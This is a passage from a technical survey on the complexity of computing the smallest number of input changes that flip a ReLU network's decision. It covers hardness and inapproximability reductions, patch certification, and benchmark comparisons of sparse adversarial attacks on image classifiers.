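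A ReLU network needs only two hidden units to encode this. Let u and v be the first and second models' sums, each minus its own threshold. The smaller of u and v equals u − max(0, u − v). One hidden unit computes max(0, u − v), and the other can pass on the first model's sum because that sum is never negative. Let the margin be −1/2 minus the smaller of u and v. This margin is −1/2 for a correct choice of k inputs all set to 1, and at least 1/2 if no correct choice exists.

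Two hidden units have only four patterns of activity, so solving four linear programmes is enough to find the smallest L1 or L∞ change. For L0, four are also enough to find the best values once we know which inputs to change, so all the difficulty comes from choosing those inputs. This difficulty depends on weights with many digits, because a table of reachable totals solves Subset Sum quickly when the numbers are small.

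### Counting the sets of pixels

If k is fixed, the number of sets of k pixels grows at most polynomially with the number of pixels n, because it is at most nᵏ. Only sets of exactly k pixels need to be checked, since every smaller set lies inside one of them. The table shows the number of these sets for a 28 × 28 image and the time needed to check them all at one millisecond per set.

| Budget k | Sets in a 28 × 28 image | Time at 1 ms per set | Sets in a 224 × 224 image |
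|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 0.8 seconds | 50,176 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 5 minutes | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 80,007,984 | 22 hours | 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 6 months | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 77 years | 2.6 × 10²¹ |

Parameterised complexity studies whether we can avoid this kind of growth. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where f can be any function and the exponent c does not depend on k. Such an algorithm can be fast for large n when k is small.

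Vertex Cover is fixed-parameter tractable. A cover must include at least one end of every edge, so an algorithm can pick any uncovered edge, try adding each end, and repeat. After k choices there are at most 2ᵏ cases, which is 32 for a budget of five. The Vertex Cover network therefore does not rule out a fast algorithm for small budgets.

### Why nᵏ is hard to beat

Dominating Set is a better source of hardness for small budgets. A dominating set is a set of vertices such that every vertex of the graph is either in the set or adjacent to a member of it. We can encode the problem in a network with one input and one hidden unit per vertex. The unit for vertex v outputs

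max(0, 1 − xᵥ − the sum of xᵤ over all neighbours u of v).

The margin is the sum of these outputs minus 1/2, and every input starts at 0. As with Vertex Cover, a hidden unit still outputs 1 if the changed inputs include neither its vertex nor any of that vertex's neighbours, so k* is the size of the smallest dominating set.

The branching method for Vertex Cover is much less useful for Dominating Set, because a vertex with 100 neighbours gives 101 cases to try instead of two. *On the possibility of faster SAT algorithms* (Pǎtraşcu and Williams, 2010) describes Dominating Set with parameter k as a standard W[2]-complete problem. W[1], W[2] and so on are classes of problems that researchers believe are not fixed-parameter tractable. They are defined by the problem of deciding whether setting exactly k inputs of a logical circuit to 1 can make its output true. For W[2], any path through the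 circuit may contain at most two gates with three or more inputs. Dominating Set fits this description because each vertex needs at least one chosen vertex among itself and its neighbours (an OR), and this must hold for all vertices (an AND).

The network has the same k as the graph, so the minimum-change problem is W[2]-hard in k, even with one hidden layer. If it had an algorithm running in time f(k) · nᶜ, so would every problem in W[2]. Similarly, Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem for tree ensembles is W[1]-hard in the number of trees. For 0/1 inputs and weights with few digits, Barceló and colleagues show that the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, assuming that the classes in a related series, defined by circuits of majority gates, keep getting larger.

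W[2]-hardness alone would allow an algorithm that takes, say, n^(k/2) steps. To rule this out, we need a stronger assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns formulas like those in 3-SAT but with clauses of any length. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and the hypothesis implies that no algorithm can test satisfiability for all such formulas in 1.99ⁿ steps, or in cⁿ steps for any c below 2.

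Pǎtraşcu and Williams connect this to Dominating Set by splitting the variables into k groups. For a formula with 60 variables and k = 3, each group has 20 variables and about a million possible assignments. Each of these assignments becomes a vertex, joined to all the others in its group. Each clause also becomes a vertex, joined to the assignments that make it true. Each group then gets one extra vertex, joined only to that group's assignments. These extra vertices force a dominating set of size three to use each group once. Such a set can dominate all the clauses only if its three partial assignments together satisfy the formula.

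The graph has roughly N = k · 2^(n/k) vertices, plus one for each clause. An algorithm that solves Dominating Set in N^(k−δ) steps, for some δ > 0, would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(n(1−δ/k)) steps, which contradicts the hypothesis. This holds for every fixed k ≥ 3, and the network encoding extends the result to k*. For k = 2, reading a dense graph already takes about N² steps.

The hidden layer can be much smaller than in the Dominating Set network if we use one input for each partial assignment and one hidden unit for each clause and each group. For the formula with 60 variables, that gives about three million inputs, but only three more hidden units than clauses. A related theorem by Pǎtraşcu and Williams about covering a small set of elements shows that beating nᵏ, even for k = 2, would give a faster algorithm for such formulas.

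These lower bounds depend on unproven assumptions, and Pǎtraşcu and Williams suggest that their reductions could be a way to attack the satisfiability problem. Surprisingly fast algorithms exist for similar problems. One finds a clique of k vertices (every two of them adjacent) in about n^(0.793k) steps, even though that problem is W[1]-complete. For Dominating Set with k of at least 7, the best method Pǎtraşcu and Williams describe still takes about nᵏ steps, compared with n^(k+1) for exhaustive search.

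### Finding the values

Once we fix the k coordinates that may change, the network becomes a function of k variables. Trying every pattern of active units among h hidden units would take 2^h linear programmes, but most of those patterns cannot occur when k is small.

With two variables and one hidden layer, each hidden unit switches on or off along a line in the plane. The lines from 300 such units divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. The network is linear within each region, so solving one linear programme per region finds the smallest margin. With five variables, there are at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions.

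*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends this to deeper networks. With d free inputs, ℓ − 1 hidden layers and at most w units per layer, listing and checking the regions takes about w^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network. If each of the k changes affects one number, d equals k, and repeating the calculation for every set of k coordinates multiplies the time by at most nᵏ. If the budget k and the number of layers are fixed, we can therefore determine in polynomial time whether k changes can flip the decision.

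The polynomial is large. With 784 greyscale pixels, one hidden layer of 300 units and a budget of two, this method may need 1.4 × 10¹⁰ linear programmes. If the budget counts colour pixels, each change lets three numbers vary, so d is 3k and the exponent for the values triples.

Froese and colleagues also show that the exponent must grow with d in the worst case, even though nobody has to choose which coordinates to change. They start from a graph whose vertices have d colours and ask for a clique with one vertex of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input is a code number for the chosen vertex. It works as follows:

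1. For each colour, a group of hidden units produces a narrow spike of height 1 around the code number of every vertex with that colour.
2. For each pair of colours, other units add the two inputs and produce a spike around every total that corresponds to an edge. The code numbers are chosen so that each total identifies a single pair of vertices.
3. The output adds up all the spikes. It reaches d + d(d − 1)/2 if the graph has the required clique, and is at least 1 lower if not.

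We can rescale the code numbers to lie between 0 and 1, so the construction also works for pixels. The construction shows that verification is W[1]-hard in d with one hidden layer, and W[ℓ − 1]-hard with ℓ − 1 hidden layers. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, the exponent in any algorithm's running time must grow at least in proportion to d.

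Even a budget of one input change doesn't make the problem easy if the network can be arbitrarily deep. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with a single input can produce a positive output is NP-hard when the number of layers is unlimited. A deep network can repeatedly fold the input's range, doubling the number of linear pieces each time, so a single grey pixel can have exponentially many cases to check.

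### Changes confined to a patch

An attacker whose changes must form a single patch, such as a sticker, has far fewer places to choose from. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of positions for a square patch with side s in a square image with side m as (m − s + 1)². A 5 × 5 patch has 576 positions in a 28 × 28 image, whereas there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose any 25 pixels. For a patch of fixed size, the number of positions grows only linearly with the number of pixels in the image.

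For each patch position, Chiang and colleagues let the pixels inside the patch range from 0 to 1 and hold all the others fixed. They compute guaranteed ranges for the network's outputs and take the lowest margin over all positions. Checking every position is feasible when certifying an image, but during training they use only a sample. A certificate for a square patch also covers any shape that fits inside it.

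The same 576 checks also cover irregular patches, because any five pixels connected edge to edge fit inside a 5 × 5 square. We could also list the shapes directly. Five pixels can be connected in 63 ways, counting rotations and reflections separately, so there are fewer than 50,000 placements in the image, compared with 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. The number of shapes that k connected pixels can form depends only on k, so the work grows as f(k) · n, which is probably impossible to achieve for scattered pixels.

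The number of possible positions grows rapidly again when several separate patches are allowed. Two 5 × 5 patches already have about 166,000 pairs of positions, and each further patch multiplies the count. Finding the worst values inside a patch is also difficult, even when its position is known. A 5 × 5 patch has 25 free inputs in greyscale and 75 in colour, and even 25 is far too many for listing regions to be practical. Chiang and colleagues avoid this search by computing ranges that may be wider than the true ones, so their method can fail to certify an image that no patch can flip.

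## Can the smallest number of changes be approximated with a guarantee?

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of two of k* for every ReLU network, although such an algorithm would be nearly as useful as an exact one. Vertex Cover networks do allow this guarantee, because Vertex Cover has an efficient algorithm that achieves it. The algorithm picks any edge with neither end in the cover so far, adds both ends, and repeats until every edge has an end in the cover. The picked edges share no vertices, and every cover needs at least one end of each, so the result is at most twice the size of the smallest cover. Setting the corresponding inputs to 1 flips the network's decision with at most 2k* changes.

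### A logarithmic barrier

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, prove a similar result for the L1 distance. They define a certifier's approximation ratio as the true minimum distance divided by the lower bound it returns. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every ReLU network with n neurons, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The natural logarithm ln n is about 7 for a thousand neurons and 14 for a million. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is a constant c between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm running in 2^(o(nᶜ)) time can guarantee this ratio.

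The theorem applies to attacks as well as certifiers. If a lower bound L is always at least 1/α of the true minimum, then αL is an upper bound that is always at most α times the minimum. Dividing by α turns such an upper bound into a lower bound, so the two bounds are equally hard to compute.

The proof starts from Set Cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given collection so that every element belongs to at least one chosen set. Vertex Cover is the special case in which the elements are a graph's edges and each set contains the edges that touch one vertex.

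NP-hardness alone does not rule out a good approximation. For example, a reduction might produce a smallest cover of 100 sets when the answer to the original problem is "yes" and 101 when it is "no". An algorithm with a ratio of 1.1 could then return 101 sets in both cases. Ruling out a ratio requires a reduction in which the two minimums differ by more than that factor. Such reductions usually build on the PCP theorem, which shows how to convert a logical formula into a list of tests on a written proof, each reading only a fixed number of bits. If the formula is satisfiable, some proof passes every test, and otherwise no proof passes more than half of them.

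*Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (Dinur and Steurer, 2013) proves that approximating Set Cover with n elements within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n is NP-hard for every ε > 0. Feige had earlier ruled out the same factor for polynomial-time algorithms under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. According to *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021), a 1998 theorem by Raz implied that no such algorithm achieves a factor below a quarter of log n, provided that some NP problems take more than n^(O(log log n)) steps.

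Weng and colleagues encode a collection of d sets in a network as follows:

1. Each set has an input u, which starts at 0. Two hidden units turn it into the value −max(0, 1/d − u) + max(0, u − 1 + 1/d), which is positive only if u is greater than 1 − 1/d.
2. Each element takes the largest of these values among the sets that contain it.
3. The output is the smallest value over all elements, and the decision flips when it becomes positive.

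To flip the decision, an attacker must raise the inputs for some cover above 1 − 1/d. The minimum L1 distance is therefore 1 − 1/d times the size of the smallest cover, so an algorithm that approximated one would approximate the other equally well. Because of step 1, the attacker can't reduce the distance by raising many inputs part of the way. That was possible in the ring of five vertices, where raising every input to 0.45 gave a smaller L1 distance than setting three of them to 1.

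The theorem counts each maximum or minimum as one neuron, but building one from ReLU units takes more than one unit. The barrier is still logarithmic in the number of ReLU units, though the constant in front of the logarithm may be smaller than 1.

### The same barrier for L0

For L0 a simpler network is enough, because a partial change costs as much as a full one. Give each set an input that starts at 0, and give each element one hidden unit that outputs

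max(0, 1 − the sum of the inputs for the sets that contain the element).

Let g be the sum of these outputs and let the margin be g − 1/2. By the same argument as for Vertex Cover, k* is the size of the smallest cover.

This network has one hidden unit per element, so Dinur and Steurer's bound carries over with the same constant. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n of k* on every network with n hidden units. Before their main theorem, Weng and colleagues prove the same limit for inputs of 0 and 1, using nearly the same hidden units. They state it for L1, but L1 and L0 distances are equal on such inputs, so their result also applies to k*.

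On Set Cover networks, a greedy attack comes close to this barrier. At each step it changes the input that lowers g the most. Suppose 14 elements are arranged in two rows and seven columns, with five sets: the top row, the bottom row, columns 1 to 4, columns 5 and 6, and column 7.

| Input that the greedy attack sets to 1 | Elements newly covered | g | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14 | 13.5 |
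| Columns 1 to 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Columns 5 and 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Column 7 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

The greedy attack makes three changes, but the two rows form a cover, so k* is 2. The gap widens with more columns. With 1,023 columns, split into blocks of 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, the greedy attack changes ten inputs and k* is still 2.

Its ratio is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s, or roughly ln s + 0.6, where s is the size of the largest set. The guarantee depends on submodularity, which here means that making a change later never lowers g by more than making it earlier would have, because other changes may already have covered some of its elements. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) attributes the general form of this guarantee to Wolsey (1982).

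Most networks do not have this property. Two changes can flip a decision that neither affects alone, as with the single ReLU unit that defeated sorting. Bassan, Huang and Katz find the same problem when the new values are random rather than chosen by an attacker. Take the decision "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" at the input (1, 1, 1). Randomising x₁ alone never flips it, but if x₂ is already random, randomising x₁ as well raises the chance of a flip from 0 to 1/4. (Their appendix lists the chance that the decision stays the same instead, but the conclusion is unaffected.)

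A global version of the problem looks for one set of features that changes the prediction often enough on average over a whole dataset. If the features are independent, this average is submodular, and the greedy algorithm's approximation ratio grows only logarithmically with the size of the dataset. The guarantee does not apply to the classifier's robustness on a single image.

### Ruling out much larger ratios

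If a network might have no adversarial example, we can rule out every finite approximation ratio. The 3-SAT network that starts with every coordinate at 1/2 has an adversarial example only if the formula is satisfiable. Any algorithm with a finite ratio must distinguish a finite k* from an infinite one, so it would solve 3-SAT.

This argument is less relevant to image classifiers, whose decisions are usually easy to flip by changing enough pixels. The following construction avoids the problem by giving every network an adversarial example known in advance. It is a derivation, not a published theorem, and the closest published results are discussed after it.

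Take a 3-SAT formula with m variables in which each clause uses three different variables. Assume that setting every variable to false does not satisfy it, since otherwise there is nothing to decide. The network has one input xᵢ for each variable and N more inputs yⱼ, which serve as padding. All of them start at 0 and can rise to 1. As before, q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the three entries in a clause, with a negated variable counting as 1 − x. Let

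g = Σ max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) + Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ),

h = Σ max(0, 1 − yⱼ),

where the first sum in g runs over the clauses and the second over the variables. The margin is min(g, h) − 1/2. At the starting input at least one clause is false, so g is at least 1, and h is N. The margin is therefore positive.

An attacker can flip the decision by bringing either g or h below 1/2. Bringing h below 1/2 requires changing every padding input, because any yⱼ left at 0 adds 1 to the sum. Setting all N of them to 1 makes h equal to 0, so an adversarial example with N changes always exists.

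If the formula is satisfiable, setting the xᵢ to a satisfying assignment makes g equal to 0. This takes at most m changes, so k* is at most m.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is always at least 1. Whatever values the xᵢ take, rounding each one to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves some clause false, so all three of its entries round to 0. Let s be the sum of these entries before rounding. The clause contributes at least 1 − s to g. Each entry equals the distance from its variable to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the three variables contribute s to the second sum, which brings the total to at least 1. The attacker therefore has to change all the padding inputs, and k* is exactly N.

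The earlier 3-SAT network multiplied the second sum by the number of clauses. This argument shows that any coefficient of at least 1 is enough.

We can make the gap between m and N as wide as we like. Let n = m + N be the total number of inputs, and suppose an efficient algorithm guaranteed a ratio of n^(1−δ) for some δ between 0 and 1. Choose N to be about m^(2/δ), which is polynomial in m because δ is fixed. For δ = 1/2, the ratio is √n and N is about m⁴, so a formula with 100 variables gives a network with about 10⁸ inputs and a guaranteed ratio of about 10⁴. The algorithm must then return at most about 100 × 10⁴ = 10⁶ if the formula is satisfiable and at least 10⁸ if it is not, so we could use its answer to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The same calculation works for every δ, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio of n^(1−δ) unless P = NP.

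This result is almost the worst possible. For any network that has an adversarial example, k* lies between 1 and n, so an algorithm that always outputs n has an approximation ratio of n.

Removing a single clause from a formula can sharply reduce k*. The formula with all eight clauses on three variables is unsatisfiable. With 781 padding inputs, the network has 784 inputs, as many as a 28 × 28 image has pixels, and k* is 781. Removing the clause "not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃" takes away one hidden unit and leaves a formula that is satisfied only when all three variables are true, so k* drops to 3. Changing only one or two inputs never brings the margin below its starting value of 1/2, so a greedy attack has nothing to guide it towards the right three inputs.

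A formula with three variables is easy to check by brute force, but no known method is fast for every formula with thousands of variables. Replacing the threshold of 1/2 with any other number strictly between 0 and 1 leaves k* the same, so rounding errors do not cause the difficulty.

The minimum of g and h needs a second hidden layer, but a slightly different margin needs only one:

g − C · max(0, y₁ + … + y_N − N + 1) − 1/2,

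where C is the number of clauses. The extra hidden unit outputs 0 if any padding input is still 0, and outputs 1 when all of them are 1, which lowers the margin enough to flip the decision. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

Padding also strengthens the result for L1. In the network with two hidden layers, if the formula is unsatisfiable, the attacker must raise the padding inputs by more than N − 1/2 in total, whereas a satisfying assignment requires a total change of at most m. For inputs between 0 and 1, L1 is therefore harder to approximate than the logarithmic barrier implies.

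### Buying a ratio with exponential time

If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the padded networks also imply that no algorithm can guarantee a ratio of n^(1−δ) in 2^(o(n^(δ/2))) steps, because m is about n^(δ/2). Guarantees become possible with more time than this.

For example, we can group the 784 pixels of a digit into its 28 rows. Let b be the smallest number of rows an attacker needs to flip the decision when every pixel in those rows may change. Any k* pixels lie in at most k* rows, so b is at most k*. Changing b rows changes at most 28b pixels, so k* is at most 28b. This gives a ratio of 28 for every network that has an adversarial example. Finding b may require checking all 2²⁸ sets of rows, about 268 million, and each check is itself NP-hard for arbitrary networks. Using seven bands of four rows reduces the number of sets to 128 but raises the ratio to 112.

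### The closest published results

In *Minimal Distance of Propositional Models* (2015), Behrisch, Hermann and colleagues study the same question for logical formulas instead of networks. They start from an assignment that need not satisfy a formula and look for a satisfying assignment that differs from it in the fewest variables. If a network computes the formula on inputs of 0 and 1, and the starting assignment makes the formula false, the smallest number of differing variables is k*. The difficulty of the problem depends on which types of condition the formula may contain. They give polynomial-time algorithms for some types and prove various degrees of hardness for the others, using classes such as APX (problems with an efficient algorithm whose ratio is constant) and poly-APX (problems where the ratio may grow polynomially with n).

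For neural networks, Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a close variant of k* within a bounded ratio, unless P = NP. In this variant, the values of the changed features are drawn from a probability distribution, and the decision must flip with at least a given probability. The result holds even if the distribution comes from a dataset with a single entry.

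*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) claims that an approximation ratio of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard to achieve for an even closer problem, which is to find the smallest set of features that must keep their current values to preserve a decision when all other features switch to fixed baseline values. Suppose all features are 0 or 1, each baseline value is the opposite of the current one, and the baseline input has the other label. Keeping a feature is then the same as changing it from its baseline value, so the size of the smallest set is k* for the baseline input.

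The proof does not establish this, because its reduction does not preserve ratios. It reduces from the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, for which achieving that ratio is NP-hard, but the features that we must keep correspond to the vertices outside the clique. If two graphs with 1,000 vertices have largest cliques of 10 and 100 vertices, the clique sizes differ by a factor of ten, but the numbers of vertices outside them, 990 and 900, differ by only 10%. The vertices outside a clique also form a vertex cover of the graph whose edges join the non-adjacent pairs, so the simple algorithm for Vertex Cover achieves a ratio of 2 on every network that this proof constructs.

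The claim is true, and another proof in the same paper nearly shows it. To prove NP-hardness, the paper takes a formula φ and builds a classifier for "φ, or all the variables are true". With n variables, the second condition offers an alternative to satisfying φ that takes n changes, but satisfying φ may take as many as n − 1, so the gap may be only one change. Replacing the second condition with "all N padding variables are true" widens the gap and proves the claim. The padded network above extends this idea to inputs with any value between 0 and 1.

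### A valid bound and a guaranteed-tight bound

A valid lower bound on k* is still easy to compute despite these results. Flipping a decision always takes at least one change, so "k* is at least 1" holds for every classifier and requires no computation. It is hard to guarantee in advance that the bound will be close to k* on every network.

The padded networks show where any efficient, sound certifier must give a weak bound. On a satisfiable formula, its lower bound cannot exceed k*, so it is at most m. If the bound were always greater than m on unsatisfiable formulas, the certifier would solve 3-SAT. Unless P = NP, there are therefore unsatisfiable formulas for which its bound is at most m although the true minimum is N. The classifier is extremely robust on the given input in these cases, but the certifier cannot prove it. Under the same assumption, an efficient attack can find only adversarial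 examples with N or more changes on some satisfiable formulas, although m changes are enough.

Proving that k* is greater than m for one of these networks amounts to proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. If NP ≠ coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability, so for some of these networks there is no short proof for the certifier to find.

All these networks were built to encode combinatorial problems, and the theorems do not show how often training produces similar ones. They therefore do not imply that bounds on trained networks are loose. On small trained networks, Weng and colleagues report lower bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum for L∞. Later work has measured the gap for L0, and Deng and colleagues compute valid lower bounds on the margin when an attacker may change a limited number of pixels. But the theorems do not rule out trained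 networks on which every efficient certifier gives a poor bound.

We can also establish a ratio for a single input by running both a certifier and an attack, even if neither method guarantees a ratio in advance. If the certifier proves that k* is at least 4 and the attack finds an adversarial example with 7 changes, each bound is within a factor of 7/4 = 1.75 of k*.

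## How close do search methods come to the smallest set of changes?

The approximation theorems do not determine how close attacks come to k* on trained networks. Minimum-norm attacks search for an adversarial example with as few changes as possible. Fixed-budget attacks search for any adversarial example with at most k changes, so finding a small upper bound on k* with one requires running it for several values of k.

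### From saliency maps to random search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) lists greedy saliency methods among the earliest sparse attacks. The best known is JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack of 2016. It uses the network's gradient (the rate at which each class score changes as each input changes) to pick the inputs whose changes would most favour a chosen wrong class. It changes those inputs, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the decision flips. It never undoes a change, so any unnecessary early change still counts toward the final total.

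Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts by letting every pixel change and uses an L2 attack to find an adversarial example with a small L2 distance. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributes to the misclassification. The attack fixes the pixel with the smallest product at its original value and runs the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last adversarial example it found.

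The one-pixel attack changes only one pixel and does not use gradients. According to *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026), researchers often use differential evolution because choosing a pixel is a discrete problem. This method keeps a population of candidates, each with a position and a colour. It creates new candidates by adding the difference between two of them to a third, and replaces an old candidate when a new one comes closer to flipping the decision. A 32 × 32 image with 8-bit colour allows about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ combinations of position and colour, and the search tries only a tiny fraction of them.

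SparseFool (2019) approximates the decision boundary near the image by a flat surface and solves the resulting linear problem. But its solver takes the coordinates in order of weight rather than by how much each can reduce the margin. On the five-input linear classifier solved earlier by sorting, this order needs four changes instead of three.

Sparse-RS (2022) is a fixed-budget random search. It starts with k random pixels and sets each of their colour channels to 0 or 1. At every step it swaps some of these pixels for others chosen at random, and keeps the swap only if the loss (a measure of how far the network is from making a mistake) falls. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. One half of Ruan and colleagues' anytime method also generates upper bounds.

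### How σ-zero works

The number of changed inputs gives gradient descent nothing to follow. It stays the same while a change shrinks and drops by 1 only when the change reaches zero. For σ-zero, a minimum-norm attack, Cinà and colleagues replace the count with a smooth surrogate. If δᵢ is the change to input i, the surrogate is

S(δ) = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

| Size of one change | Contribution to the true count | Contribution to S |
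|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 |

The attack minimises the loss plus S(δ)/d, where d is the number of inputs. The loss is the margin plus 1 while the network gives the correct label, and 0 once it gives a wrong one. Since S(δ)/d is always less than 1, every adversarial example has a lower total than every correctly classified input. The attack therefore needs no weight to balance the two terms, whereas Carlini and Wagner's approach has to search for one on each image.

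The added 1 does not affect the direction of descent, because Cinà and colleagues set its gradient to zero. While the label is correct, the attack lowers the margin and the surrogate together. After the decision flips, the loss stays at 0 and the attack lowers only the surrogate.

The surrogate has a weakness, which is that it hardly counts very small changes. If all 784 pixels of a digit move by 1/255, S is about 12. The attack therefore also uses a threshold τ, and each iteration goes as follows:

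1. Compute the gradient of the total and divide it by its largest entry in absolute value.
2. Move δ against this gradient by the step size η, which starts at 1, and clip the result so that every input stays between 0 and 1.
3. Set to zero every change smaller than τ, which starts at 0.3.
4. Reduce η along a cosine curve.
5. If the network now gives a wrong label, raise τ by 0.01η. Otherwise lower τ by the same amount.
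6. If the label is wrong and δ has fewer changes than the best result so far, save it.

The changes are sparse mainly because of the threshold. Cinà and colleagues tested the attack on two networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images with 3,072 inputs each. The full attack changed a median of 32 inputs on one network and 20 on the other. When they removed the threshold and kept the surrogate, both medians rose above 3,000. Adapting the threshold, as step 5 does, seems to matter much less, since the medians with a fixed threshold were 32 and 21.

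### Results on trained networks

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on all the test images of MNIST (28 × 28 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 images from ImageNet (larger photographs). They ran 1,000 iterations per image with the same settings throughout. The table compares σ-zero with two other minimum-norm attacks. FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) is about as fast as σ-zero. The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original. Each cell gives the median L0 distance and the average time per image.

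| Network | σ-zero | FMN | Brendel and Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-DDN | 16 (0.31 s) | 29 (0.21 s) | 19 (0.77 s) |
| MNIST, CNN-Trades | 9 (0.31 s) | 24 (0.22 s) | 89 (0.71 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist L∞ attacks | 11 (0.73 s) | 26 (0.59 s) | 16 (4.68 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist L1 attacks | 32 (0.43 s) | 52 (0.24 s) | 34 (5.28 s) |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 (1.18 s) | 12 (0.73 s) | 7 (232 s) |
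| ImageNet, trained to resist L∞ attacks | 23 (5.72 s) | 58 (4.28 s) | 31 (178 s) |

SparseFool did much worse, with medians above 460 on both MNIST networks.

These distances count individual numbers, so the median of 11 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to between 4 and 11 pixels. The medians also include images that the network already misclassifies, which have a distance of 0. If a network is 60% accurate, 40% of the distances are 0, and only about a sixth of the correctly classified images have distances below the overall median. The typical distance for a correctly classified image can therefore be much larger than the median in the table.

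Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks, stopping it as soon as it met the budget. σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 configurations. Some verification studies run σ-zero before their verifier, because finding an adversarial example shows that the network isn't robust on that image and avoids a long attempt to prove that it is.

### Attacks since σ-zero

No later attack seems to have reported smaller median distances than σ-zero on the same networks. Much of the newer work instead gives the attack a fixed budget of pixels to change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which swaps pixels like Sparse-RS but uses the gradient to propose the swaps. GRS is more likely to add a pixel when the gradient predicts a larger drop in margin, and more likely to remove one when its estimated contribution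 is smaller. It also uses the gradient to choose an extreme colour for each new pixel. It then runs the network on the new image and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. It doesn't propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap, unless it runs out of pixels to try.

The check is necessary because a gradient estimates the effect of small changes, and replacing a pixel is a large one. On one ImageNet network, changing one of the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted drops in the margin should have lowered it by about 0.07 on average, but raised it by 0.02. When GRS accepted every proposed swap, as some gradient attacks do, the share of images it failed to flip rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

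A simple calculation in the same paper shows how much the check can help. Suppose that 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attack can change at most 20 pixels, and the decision flips once 10 of the changed pixels are helpful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps to succeed.

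This model assumes that each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount whatever else has changed, so it leaves out the interactions that make k* hard to compute. In the padded 3-SAT network, for example, a search would find no improvements to keep. Trained networks look more like the simple model, at least for single swaps. Where the paper measured it, a swap's effect had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the sum of the separate effects of adding one pixel and removing the other.

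The next table gives the percentage of images that the network still classified correctly after each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. Sparse-PGD uses gradients to choose both pixels and colours and accepts every step. It has two versions, and the table shows the result of the better one for each network.

| Network | Budget (pixels) | σ-zero | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
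| CIFAR-10, trained to resist L∞ attacks | 20 | 23.3 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist L2 attacks | 20 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 78.4 | 35.2 | 75.0 | 34.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Wong and colleagues) | 50 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | 50 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 30.5 | 26.4 |

The comparison puts σ-zero at a disadvantage, because σ-zero minimises the number of individual values changed rather than the number of pixels, and it is not given the budget. The better choice of attack therefore depends on whether the budget counts pixels or individual values.

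Fixed-budget results can also give an upper bound on the median k*. With a budget of five pixels, an earlier version of GRS left 45.2% of images correctly classified on the network in the first row. The median k* for that network is therefore at most five, again counting the images it already gets wrong.

Other recent work extends sparse attacks to larger images or to attackers with less information. In *Fast LapSum*, Antczak, Książek and colleagues (2026) score every pixel, change only the K highest-scoring pixels, and improve the scores using a smooth approximation of this selection. They report a tenfold speed-up over earlier methods on images with millions of pixels. *RLGPA* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the predicted label, and uses σ-zero as a reference for what an attacker with full access can do.

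### When an attack fails

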